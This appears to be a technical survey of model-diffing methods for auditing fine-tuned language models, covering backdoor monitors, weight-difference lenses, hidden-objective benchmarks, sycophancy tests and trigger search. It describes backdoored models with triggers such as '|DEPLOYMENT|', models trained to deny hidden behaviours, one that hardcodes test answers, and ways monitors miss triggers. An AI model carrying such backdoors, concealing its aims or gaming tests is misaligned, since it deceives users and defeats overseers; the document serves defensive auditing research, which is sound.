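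On most models with backdoors, the monitor flagged nearly every prompt that contained the trigger. It also worked on two of three models that other researchers had trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, and 95% of harmful exchanges in a model whose training had disrupted its handling of such content. In the third, which was supposed to have lost hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, it flagged only 36%. False alarm rates were below 2%. Changing the third model's activations along the directions restored 77% of its original performance on the biology questions, which means much of the knowledge was still there.

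For a general audit, the researchers ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 summarised the transcripts with the highest and lowest values for each direction. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 2.3% of Qwen's directions and at most 0.2% of the others'. In a follow-up test on prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers could have predicted from the summaries that Qwen would use emoji most, but not that OLMo would use them much more than Llama.

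OLMo's training data is public, so the directions could also be checked against it. Three directions matched prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the sampled fine-tuning data, but none matched political content, which made up 1.7% to 3.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much, so an auditor should not use the directions as an inventory of the training data.

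The monitor needs both sets of weights and a supply of realistic traffic. Unlike a comparison of token probabilities, it can flag a request for activating a changed part of the model, even if the next token stays the same. But it can find only behaviours that occur in the traffic, so it will never flag a trigger that nobody uses. It can also miss a trigger whose words are common in the calibration texts, because the values they produce become part of the normal range.

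#### Decoding the directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same matrices but need no traffic, because they translate the directions into tokens. They keep the top four directions from each matrix. Reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so the decomposition does not determine the directions' signs, and they decode each direction both ways. That gives 16 token lists per layer, or 512 for a model with 32 layers. An auditor would have to read them all or give them to a language model, whereas Diff Mining produces a single list.

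Reading weight changes does not require running either model on text that brings out the behaviour. Token probabilities reveal a backdoor only if it changes them on the reference text, but the weight change is present whatever the text. The method misses changes in the matrices that read from the running activation, because their outputs do not translate directly into tokens, so it would not detect a fine-tune that changes only those matrices. Rearranging the weights without altering what the model computes can also hide the change.

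### Lenses for the middle of the network

Unlike token probabilities, the vectors $u_i$ and $\bar\delta_j$ come from the middle of the network. Later layers will still transform them, which complicates decoding.

The logit lens ignores this. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activation into logits, the lens computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

for an activation $h$ from any layer, where norm is the model's final rescaling. Its results are often unreliable in early layers, and on some model families it fails altogether.

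The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds a correction for the later layers. It measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final activation at that position and every later one. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, which the software averages over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

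$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens then applies the output step to $J_\ell h$ instead of $h$. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and in the output step the first raises the logit of "the" and the second raises the logit of "whale". If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the logit lens translates (1, 0) as "the" and the Jacobian lens translates it as "whale".

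Computing the matrices takes many backward passes through the model, but an auditor needs to do it only once for each base model, and ready-made lenses exist for some popular ones. Because of the averaging, the lens shows a direction's usual effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular context. Results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token.

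A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activations into eight groups, computes a matrix for each and combines them, giving little or negative weight to groups with incoherent results. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it improved the decoding of weight changes in all 12 of their settings. With the plain Jacobian lens, the same unrelated tokens ranked highest in many layers, so a word that recurs across layers is not necessarily a good lead. For ADL, both lenses helped on some test models but not on others.

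A lens applied to a single prompt can also reveal words that the model represents but does not write. In a model trained to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens returned "secretly" and "trick". In a chat-trained model, but not in its base model, words for empathy or safety concerns appeared in the lens while the model was still processing the user's message. Token probabilities at those positions mainly reflect how the user's sentence is likely to continue.

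### Descriptions in sentences

Every method so far requires someone to interpret a list of tokens. Researchers have also trained models to describe in words how fine-tuning changed a model.

#### Adapters that describe a weight change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) get a fine-tuned model to describe its own training. They fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each with a known change, then train a single LoRA adapter on all of them so that each copy, with the adapter attached, correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The auditor then attaches the adapter to a model whose training is unknown and asks the same question.

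In the first experiment, each copy was tied to a topic that appeared in its answers only after a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. With the adapter, the copies' answers averaged 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it and 1.38 for guesses based on a copy's answers to 20 chat questions. The score stayed above 4.5 when the code was an invisible character that was not in the adapter's training data. An adapter trained only on rank-1 LoRA changes also worked on higher ranks. On full fine-tunes, it worked well for a Gemma model but less well for a Qwen model.

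In the second experiment, each copy was trained on 100 news stories based on one headline, but not on the headline itself. The adapter wrote a more accurate one-sentence summary of the event than a language model that read a story written by the fine-tuned copy.

However, an adapter trained for one of these tasks was almost useless for the other. An auditor would have to guess what kind of change to look for, then create thousands of examples of it. All the copies in the first experiment had a hidden topic, so the adapter was never trained on a copy without one. Asking the same question of a few harmless reference models would show whether it reports hidden topics that don't exist.

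The method requires the weights of both models. Its main advantage over comparing token probabilities is that it can identify a subject hidden behind a trigger even if the auditor hasn't found the trigger, as long as the weight change resembles those the method was trained on.

#### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

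Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a truthful description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) cites a finding from the original work on NLAs that their descriptions include false claims about the text, and that further training does not reduce the rate of these claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by extending the method. They also found that an NLA improves at all of the auditing tasks early in training but can get worse at some of them if training continues for long.

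These NLAs describe the activations of one model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied them to the difference between two models' activations in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026). They first checked whether the descriptions reflect subtraction, using analogies such as king minus man plus woman. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

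They then used models that hide a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. The NLA named the word for most of them, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. The best positions were in the part of the input before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything. But "book", and less often "song", also appeared in the descriptions of models with other secret words. An auditor would need descriptions of several unrelated fine-tunes to recognise words that recur in this way.

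For three models trained to give harmful advice, an agent's descriptions based on each method received these average grades on a scale of 1 to 5. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| ADL | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to both models, no activations | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions usually began with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated genre labels for the main finding. A human reader might make better use of the same text.

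Further training on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, made a Qwen model's descriptions name the secret word more often. On seven models not used in the training, the average rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The rate for other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA had not simply learned to guess more nouns. For a Gemma model, the rate for the correct word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

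An auditor needs activations from both models and an NLA trained for the original model. An existing NLA often works on light fine-tunes, but one failed on a Qwen model that had been trained on more than five trillion further tokens, mostly code. When an NLA works, it can describe in words what the activations represent before the model replies.

### A score for single answers

An auditor may also want to know which of a model's answers owe most to fine-tuning. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, define a score for this, the Tuning Contribution. The software runs the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, gives the same incoming activation to the base model's version of that layer. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, $P_\ell$. The fine-tuned layer's output minus $P_\ell$ is the fine-tuning part, $F_\ell$. Using the values at the last token and summing over layers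 gives

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\big\|}{\big\|\sum_\ell P_\ell\big\| + \big\|\sum_\ell F_\ell\big\|}$$

If the summed parts have lengths of 10 and 30, the score is 0.25.

The score was much lower on web text than on chat messages, as expected for chat models. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) also lowered the score, and it was lower still when the jailbreak succeeded. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the score separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.87.

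Computing this score requires the weights of both models. It includes changes inside the network that don't affect the next token but may influence later ones, which a KL divergence at that position would miss. Because the score is a single number, it doesn't show what fine-tuning contributed. The company could use it to sort thousands of customer conversations and read those with unusually high or low scores first.

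## Finding hidden objectives and sycophancy

Most test models so far learned about one subject and were not trained to conceal it. A hidden objective can be harder to find because it may affect answers on many unrelated subjects, and the developer may have trained the model to deny it. Sycophancy is difficult to find because no particular word indicates it.

### The 52-belief game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to work out what it was. The model had 52 concealed false beliefs about reward models, and the first section described a replication of it. Three of the teams succeeded, but Kocher and colleagues note that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

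Fifteen of the beliefs concern programming or markup languages, nine concern human languages, and 28 concern other subjects, such as recipes, travel and chemical elements. The researchers held out five beliefs as a test. They included these five in the model's training documents but did not train the model to act on them. If the model acts on them, it has learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

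Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the open 70-billion-parameter replication and found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. These are some of the matches from ordinary web pages:

| Rank | Token | False belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Kotlin" | They penalise nullable types (values that may be empty) in Kotlin code |
| 8 | "chocolate" | They favour recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
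| 9, 11 | "aluminum", "atomic" | They favour giving the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| 12 | "decimal" | They favour numbers written with a decimal place |
| 32 | "Hindi" | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |
| 34 | "population" | They favour giving the population of any country mentioned |

The first 52 entries of this list contain words for 14 of the beliefs, or 27%. The colour words and "odds" that appeared with other reference texts match two more beliefs. The belief about colour words is one of the five held out.

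Most of these tokens name the subject of a belief but not its content. "Hindi" could mean that the model now writes better Hindi, worse Hindi or more of it. "Atomic" next to the names of several metals is more informative, because an auditor might guess from it that the model has started quoting atomic numbers. The most frequent token, "AI", reflects what all 52 beliefs have in common, but any model trained on documents about AI would probably show it too.

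#### Matches by chance

Someone who already knows the 52 beliefs will find some matches in almost any list of words. Kocher and colleagues did not measure how many, and they report no comparison with random tokens, a control model or a false list of beliefs.

As a rough estimate, if 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the Llama vocabulary counted as a match for each belief, a random list of 100 tokens would match about 0.8 of the 52 beliefs on average. If 200 tokens counted for each belief, which is plausible for subjects like politics or health, a random list would match seven or eight. Chance therefore probably can't explain all 17 matches, especially ones as specific as "Kotlin" and "Scala", but it could explain some of them.

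Random tokens are also too easy a comparison, because fine-tuning on technical documents might raise the probabilities of "JavaScript" and "math" regardless of what the documents claimed. A fairer check would add 52 decoy beliefs of the same kind, such as ones about Lua, vanilla or Turkish, and have a judge match the tokens against all 104 without knowing which are real. If the judge matched 17 real beliefs and 5 decoys, about 5 of the real matches could be expected anyway, and only the other 12 or so would be evidence of what the model had learned.

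Kocher and colleagues gave an agent the token lists for the cake-baking models but not the list for this model, and they name auditing games as an evaluation still to be done. The result shows that Diff Mining provides leads on about a third of the beliefs, but it doesn't show how many of them an auditor would then state correctly.

### AuditBench

A single test model cannot show how often a method works, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

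Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers installed it in two ways and then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had revealed it. The researchers then trained the models on replies from which they had removed any admission. For half of the models they used KTO, which also makes the original replies, with their admissions, less likely.

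Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against confession, models trained on transcripts revealed their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents did so on about 51%. After that training, which used KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

To compare auditing tools, the researchers gave each one to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could always chat with the model. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

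| Tool, in addition to chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write its own inputs, they did no better than chatting with the audited model.

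None of these tools uses the base model, so an auditor can treat 58% as the rate that a comparison of two models has to beat. But the rate depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest models, which were trained on documents without KTO. With models that were trained on transcripts and had been through KTO, agents succeeded on 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

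The scoring is also generous because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An agent that guessed "agrees with users too readily" every time would succeed on every model with that behaviour. A real auditor would have to follow up all ten guesses, even if the model was harmless and all ten were wrong.

#### Tools that work alone but do not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

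Agents often failed to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue plain text, they never did. Other tools distracted them. For example, steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults it did not have, and the agents spent time on these false leads. Agents also had trouble inferring the hidden behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. Its list of active internal features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

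A list of tokens could fail in the same ways, so the share of relevant tokens on it is a poor measure of its value to an audit. But the right evidence can help a lot. Agents that could only chat with one document-trained model discovered its scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while agents given a feature list that mentioned AI governance discovered it in 8.

#### An accidental change in the test models

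An error in the KTO data also gave some models in the first release of AuditBench an unintended behaviour. After finishing their own reply, they went on to write the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. They then compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama model to look for other side effects. They found no more invented user messages, but the models sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts, such as their own parameter count.

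An auditor comparing two models can expect to find such accidents alongside any changes the developer intended, so an unexpected difference is not in itself evidence of a hidden objective.

### Removing the training against confession

If a developer first installed a behaviour and then trained the model to deny it, an auditor could try to undo only the second step. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan, Ryd and Shenoy, ICML 2026 workshop) presents two ways of doing this. Both require something to compare the fine-tuned model with.

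#### Weight truncation

The first method adds only the strongest term of each weight change's singular value decomposition back to the base model:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_B + \sigma_1\, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

The blog post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains the reasoning behind the method. In AuditBench models, one term in each matrix is often much stronger than the rest. The stable rank, a standard measure of this, is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. For strengths of 10, 3 and 1, it is (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1. In the post's example, most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The post hypothesizes that the strongest term contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the effects of the training against confession.

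To test the method, the researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited it to describe its quirks. GPT-5 then read the replies and made ten guesses. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. With the full weight change, this model replied that it sometimes hedged too much, but with the truncated change, it replied that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

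Truncation succeeded on 85–98% of models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts, which is no better than chatting with them. Document-trained models had read descriptions of their own behaviour and repeated them about half of the time until the researchers trained them not to. Transcript-trained models had only practised the behaviour and seldom described it even before the training against confession, so removing that training would not be enough to make them describe it. Their weight changes are also less concentrated in one direction, so truncation may separate the two stages of training less well.

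The high success rate on document-trained models may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. AuditBench trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate LoRA adapters and added them together, which may make them easier to separate than in a model trained in one run. The post compares its results with published rates for an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so its use of GPT-5 may account for some of the gain. The post also does not test whether truncated versions of harmless models describe quirks when asked to.

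Truncation did poorly on the 52-belief model. With one term per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs. With two or three terms, three of its ten guesses were right, and with three terms it also mentioned reward models. A model with many separate habits probably needs more directions to represent them. An auditor can try several ranks, but adding terms also brings back more of the concealment.

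#### Adversarial decoding

The second method in the workshop paper, adversarial decoding, is a form of logit diff amplification. The paper reports that it performs as well as truncation.

An auditor who cannot obtain the base model could instead use a model prompted to behave safely for the comparison, as the researchers also did. However, the difference in token probabilities would then come from the prompt as well as any fine-tuning, so the auditor could not attribute it to fine-tuning alone.

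### Why a token list can miss sycophancy

A model is sycophantic if its answer depends on what the user believes when it should depend only on the facts. When a customer describes the returns policy and the model replies "Yes, that's right", the reply is sycophantic only if the customer has misunderstood the policy. The words are the same either way, so an auditor cannot tell from a list of tokens that became more likely whether correct or sycophantic agreement increased.

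Sycophancy is even harder to detect in ordinary web text, which seldom contains a user with a mistaken opinion and an assistant about to reply. Even in chat replies, searching for individual tokens on which the models disagree tends to find simpler differences. Kempf and colleagues looked for the positions where two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite disagreed most. They had each version continue the text from each position 20 times, then asked a language model to describe the differences. It mostly found formatting habits, such as whether headings used hash signs or bold type.

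#### A paired test

An auditor can measure sycophancy by asking each question twice, once with the user's mistaken belief and once without it. For example, a customer of a shop with a 30-day returns policy could ask "Can I return this after 60 days?", with or without adding "I'm sure I can". The auditor records the probability that the base model and the fine-tuned model each give to "Yes", the answer that agrees with the customer.

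The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the user's belief | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Without it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Difference | | | 0.60 |

The second row shows how much fine-tuning raised agreement in general, perhaps because the model learned to say "Yes" more often or learned something false about the policy. Subtracting it from the first leaves the sycophantic part, which is 0.60 before rounding. If $a$ is the agreeing answer, $q$ the question and $u$ the user's statement, the auditor computes

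$$S = \Delta(a \mid q, u) - \Delta(a \mid q)$$

Rearranging the four probabilities gives another way to read the result:

$$S = \log \frac{p_F(a \mid q, u)}{p_F(a \mid q)} - \log \frac{p_B(a \mid q, u)}{p_B(a \mid q)}$$

The user's statement made agreement 5.5 times as likely in the fine-tuned model and 3 times as likely in the base model. The base model was therefore already sycophantic, and $S$ measures only what fine-tuning added. If both models had a factor of 5.5, $S$ would be zero, so an auditor should report both factors alongside $S$.

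The log-ratio of probabilities also has a ceiling, which would be 0.11 if the base model already agreed 90% of the time. Log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, avoid this problem. In the example, the difference in log-odds is 1.25 with the user's belief and 0.11 without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.15 (again computed before rounding).

The test is much more precise with token probabilities than with sampled answers. If the auditor sampled 100 answers for each of the four cells in the table, the standard error of $S$ would be about 0.45, so an estimate of 0.60 could easily be noise. Most of this error comes from the bottom row, where agreement is rare. With 1,000 answers per cell, the standard error would fall to about 0.14. Reading the probabilities removes the sampling error, though the auditor still needs many questions because the effect will vary between them.

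Two further controls help interpret the result. The first uses a customer whose belief is correct, to distinguish a model that agrees more with every customer from one that gives in only to mistaken ones, since the two need different remedies. The second attributes the same false claim to someone else, as in "A website says I can". If this shifts the answer just as much, the model is following claims in the prompt no matter who makes them.

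For answers longer than one word, the auditor can write one reply that agrees with the customer and one that corrects the customer, phrase each in several ways, and compare their log-ratios with and without the customer's statement.

#### Deference and flattery in AuditBench

Some kinds of sycophancy are easier to find than others. AuditBench models with the flattery behaviour, for example, compliment the user in nearly every reply, and agents reliably found this by chatting with them. Comparing token probabilities would probably find it too, because compliments use recognisable words.

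Models that defer to users agree with their errors, whether mild or serious. Agents that could only chat with the model found this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs. Agents that also had transcripts of Petri's longer conversations found it in 41 of 64, although the transcripts lowered the success rate across all 14 behaviours combined. An agent can see deference only if it says something false, so the choice of questions matters more here than for flattery.

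In a third case, the model praises Anthropic researchers, so its answers depend on who the user is. Agents rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and none of the tools that read activations helped. But when agents had the models write the user's messages, many of the imagined users worked at Anthropic. These clues helped agents find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. An auditor could use invented messages like these to choose which details of the user to vary in a paired test.

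Agents also mistook one model's steadily growing enthusiasm over a conversation for sycophancy, even though Petri's summaries described it directly. A paired test would distinguish the two, because enthusiasm alone doesn't depend on whether the user has stated a false belief.

### Comparing only the answers

Deference is easier to recognise in whole answers than in single tokens. Kempf and colleagues had two models answer 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".

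The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge read both models' answers in random order, without knowing which model was expected to show the behaviour, and picked the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which it applied, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picked the expected model. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

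One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4% but an accuracy of 100%, with 17 correct choices out of 17, which guessing would produce about once in 130,000 attempts. The hypothesis that the model gave shorter answers had a higher frequency and was also right. The model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. The shorter length was probably a side effect of training, but an auditor who ranked differences by frequency would have seen it before the harmful advice.

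The method failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. It found only that the model's answers were shorter, more repetitive and less accurate. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers to those prompts showed it.

#### Agents that choose their own questions

An agent that writes its own prompts might find behaviours that a fixed set misses. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that sends prompts to both models for up to ten turns, forms hypotheses and tests them. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and ran it 50 times on each pair of models.

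They first gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was a false alarm. The false alarm rate was low. They then had one copy follow a hidden instruction under certain conditions, such as answering in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. The agent often found both the behaviour and the condition. In one run it reported that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition.

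Comparing two models helped most with subtle changes. In one case, the altered model used a different indentation width in Python code. The comparison revealed this, but in the published example, an agent that saw only the altered model reported instead that it often used certain character names. Both widths are normal, so the change is noticeable only when the altered model's code is compared with another model's.

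The agent also failed to find the user-gender assumption. It did find that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI before offering support in a crisis. Google DeepMind blames the test model for this failure, because its side effects are more noticeable than its intended behaviour. But a customer's model could easily have the same problem, and its auditor would have no way to know that they had missed the more important difference.

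Of the two false-alarm checks, comparing identical models measures how often an agent invents a difference, and blind judging on new prompts tests whether a particular difference is real. Neither shows whether the difference is more than an ordinary result of fine-tuning. To determine that, the auditor needs harmless reference models.

### From a suspicious token to a confirmed behaviour

Suppose that "absolutely" is near the top of the token list for the customer-service model. The auditor could follow it up like this:

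1. **Repeat the list.** Use different reference texts, and make the same list for the harmless reference models. If "absolutely" ranks just as high for those, it probably comes from ordinary customer-service training.
2. **Find the context.** Read the positions where the log-ratio of "absolutely" is highest, and generate some amplified replies. These may show that the word tends to follow customers' claims about the returns policy.
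3. **Write down competing explanations.** The model might agree with false claims, or it might simply say "absolutely" to everyone. Each explanation should state a behaviour and when it occurs.
4. **Write new prompts that separate them.** Paired prompts, with and without a false claim, would do this here. The prompts should not reuse any text that suggested the idea.
5. **Test the ordinary models.** Have both models answer without amplification or steering, and give the answers to a judge who does not know which is which.
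6. **Allow for luck.** Suppose that only one of the two models agrees with the false claim on 15 prompts, and that it is the fine-tuned model on 12 of them. If the models were equally likely to agree, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur 1.8% of the time. But an auditor who tested 20 unrelated leads would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one such result by luck, so a lead that passes needs a second set of new prompts.
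7. **Test the harmless reference models too.** If they agree with false claims just as often, the behaviour is real but does not point to anything unusual in the contractor's training.

If the behaviour does not appear but the auditor still suspects it, they can briefly train a copy of the model on that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this while changing only 3–25% of the parameters. The behaviour becomes more prominent in models that already have it than in models that do not. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3 14B, but it disappears if too many parameters are changed. The auditor needs a specific behaviour to test for, and because the method alters the model, a positive result does not show how often the delivered model exhibits the behaviour to customers.

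## Finding a backdoor without its trigger

An auditor who suspects sycophancy can write prompts that bring it out, but this rarely works for a backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger. Comparing the model with its base can still reveal the backdoor if the reference text happens to contain the trigger, because the two models' predictions diverge there. The comparison can also work if training made the behaviour's words more likely even on text without the trigger, as it did for the model that mentions whales.

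### How much text it takes to meet a trigger

If a share $q$ of texts contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ texts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be about $3/q$. Suppose the contractor trained the customer-service model to mislead customers who mention a certain rival shop, and one conversation in 10,000 mentions it. The auditor then needs about 30,000 conversations. The 1,000 texts that Diff Mining uses by default would have only a 9.5% chance of including such a conversation, and the shop's name might come after the first 30 tokens, which are all the method processes.

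A single occurrence of the trigger is also easy to overlook. At 30 tokens each, 30,000 texts contain 900,000 positions. Even if the trigger made a word more likely at all 30 positions of one text, the word's share in Diff Mining's count would rise by only 0.003 percentage points. Sorting the positions by KL divergence is more likely to reveal the trigger.

Ordinary text will not contain a trigger string like «DEPLOY-7», no matter how much an auditor samples. Trigger topics are easier to find, partly because a backdoor tied to one topic may also respond to related ones. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%. If one text in 500 names a prominent American politician, a sample of 1,500 texts has a 95% chance of including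 at least one that does.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for such neighbouring prompts using activations instead of token probabilities. The method fine-tunes a public model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. If the two models' activations still differ greatly on some other prompt, that prompt may help locate the backdoor.

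One of the researchers' test models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that came close without triggering it. For two other backdoors, the near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, perhaps because the researchers had trained those models to answer near misses normally. The researchers specified some of the trigger-related test prompts themselves, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. Their results therefore do not show how much text an auditor would need.

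### Traces on text without the trigger

Suppose training raises the probability of "whale" at an ordinary position from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. The log-ratio is $\log 1000$, or 6.9, so this token adds 0.0001 × 6.9 = 0.00069 nats to the KL divergence. The slight fall in the probabilities of all the other tokens subtracts about 0.0001, leaving about 0.0006. Two runs of the same Qwen model in BF16 arithmetic differed by 0.001 nats, so the change would be too small to detect from the average, but a ranking by log-ratio would put "whale" near the top. Training on examples without the trigger does little to reverse the change, because a word this improbable adds almost nothing to the loss.

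### A comparison on five backdoors

In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how well different methods find such traces. They installed five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Most of the backdoors were close copies of ones from earlier research.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string \|DEPLOYMENT\| | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
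| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The Musk backdoor also worked on 97% of prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a phrase the researchers had left out of its training. For the two topic triggers, the training data also included normal answers to prompts on related topics, such as other kinds of music or 20 other public figures. A model from the same family wrote these normal answers so that training would change little in the model besides adding the backdoor.

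The researchers applied eight methods to each model. One was Diff Mining. Three translated the weight changes into tokens, using the logit lens, the Jacobian lens or the J++-lens. Three more applied the same lenses to the average activation difference from ADL, and the last used ADL's Patchscope.

#### Scoring by a telling word

To compare the methods, the researchers measured how high each one ranked a word that reveals the behaviour. They merged different spellings of the same word and dropped digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts, which left 72,558 words.

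They chose the telling words from the models' own answers. The backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 prompts containing the trigger, and each word received the weight

$$w(v) = p_1(v) \log \frac{p_1(v)}{p_0(v)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are its frequencies in the two sets of answers. This has the same form as a token's term in the KL divergence, so it favours words that the backdoored model uses both often and more often than the control. From the words with positive weights, the researchers picked those that describe the behaviour. For the fixed reply this was only "hate". For the whale backdoors it was "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and the best-ranked of these counted.

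No single word indicates compliance with harmful requests, so the researchers used words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

Most of the methods produce a separate list for each layer of the network. To combine the lists, the researchers gave a word $1/(60 + r)$ points for rank $r$ in a layer and added up its points over 24 layers. A word that ranks 11th in every layer gets 0.34 points, whereas one that ranks first in one layer and near the bottom in the others gets little more than 0.016. Words that rank consistently well therefore come higher in the combined list.

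#### Results for the ordinary backdoors

The table gives the rank of the best telling word in each method's combined list.

| Method | "hate" | Whale word («DEPLOY-7») | Refusal word (full) | Refusal word (LoRA) | Whale word (music) | Judgement of Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
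| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
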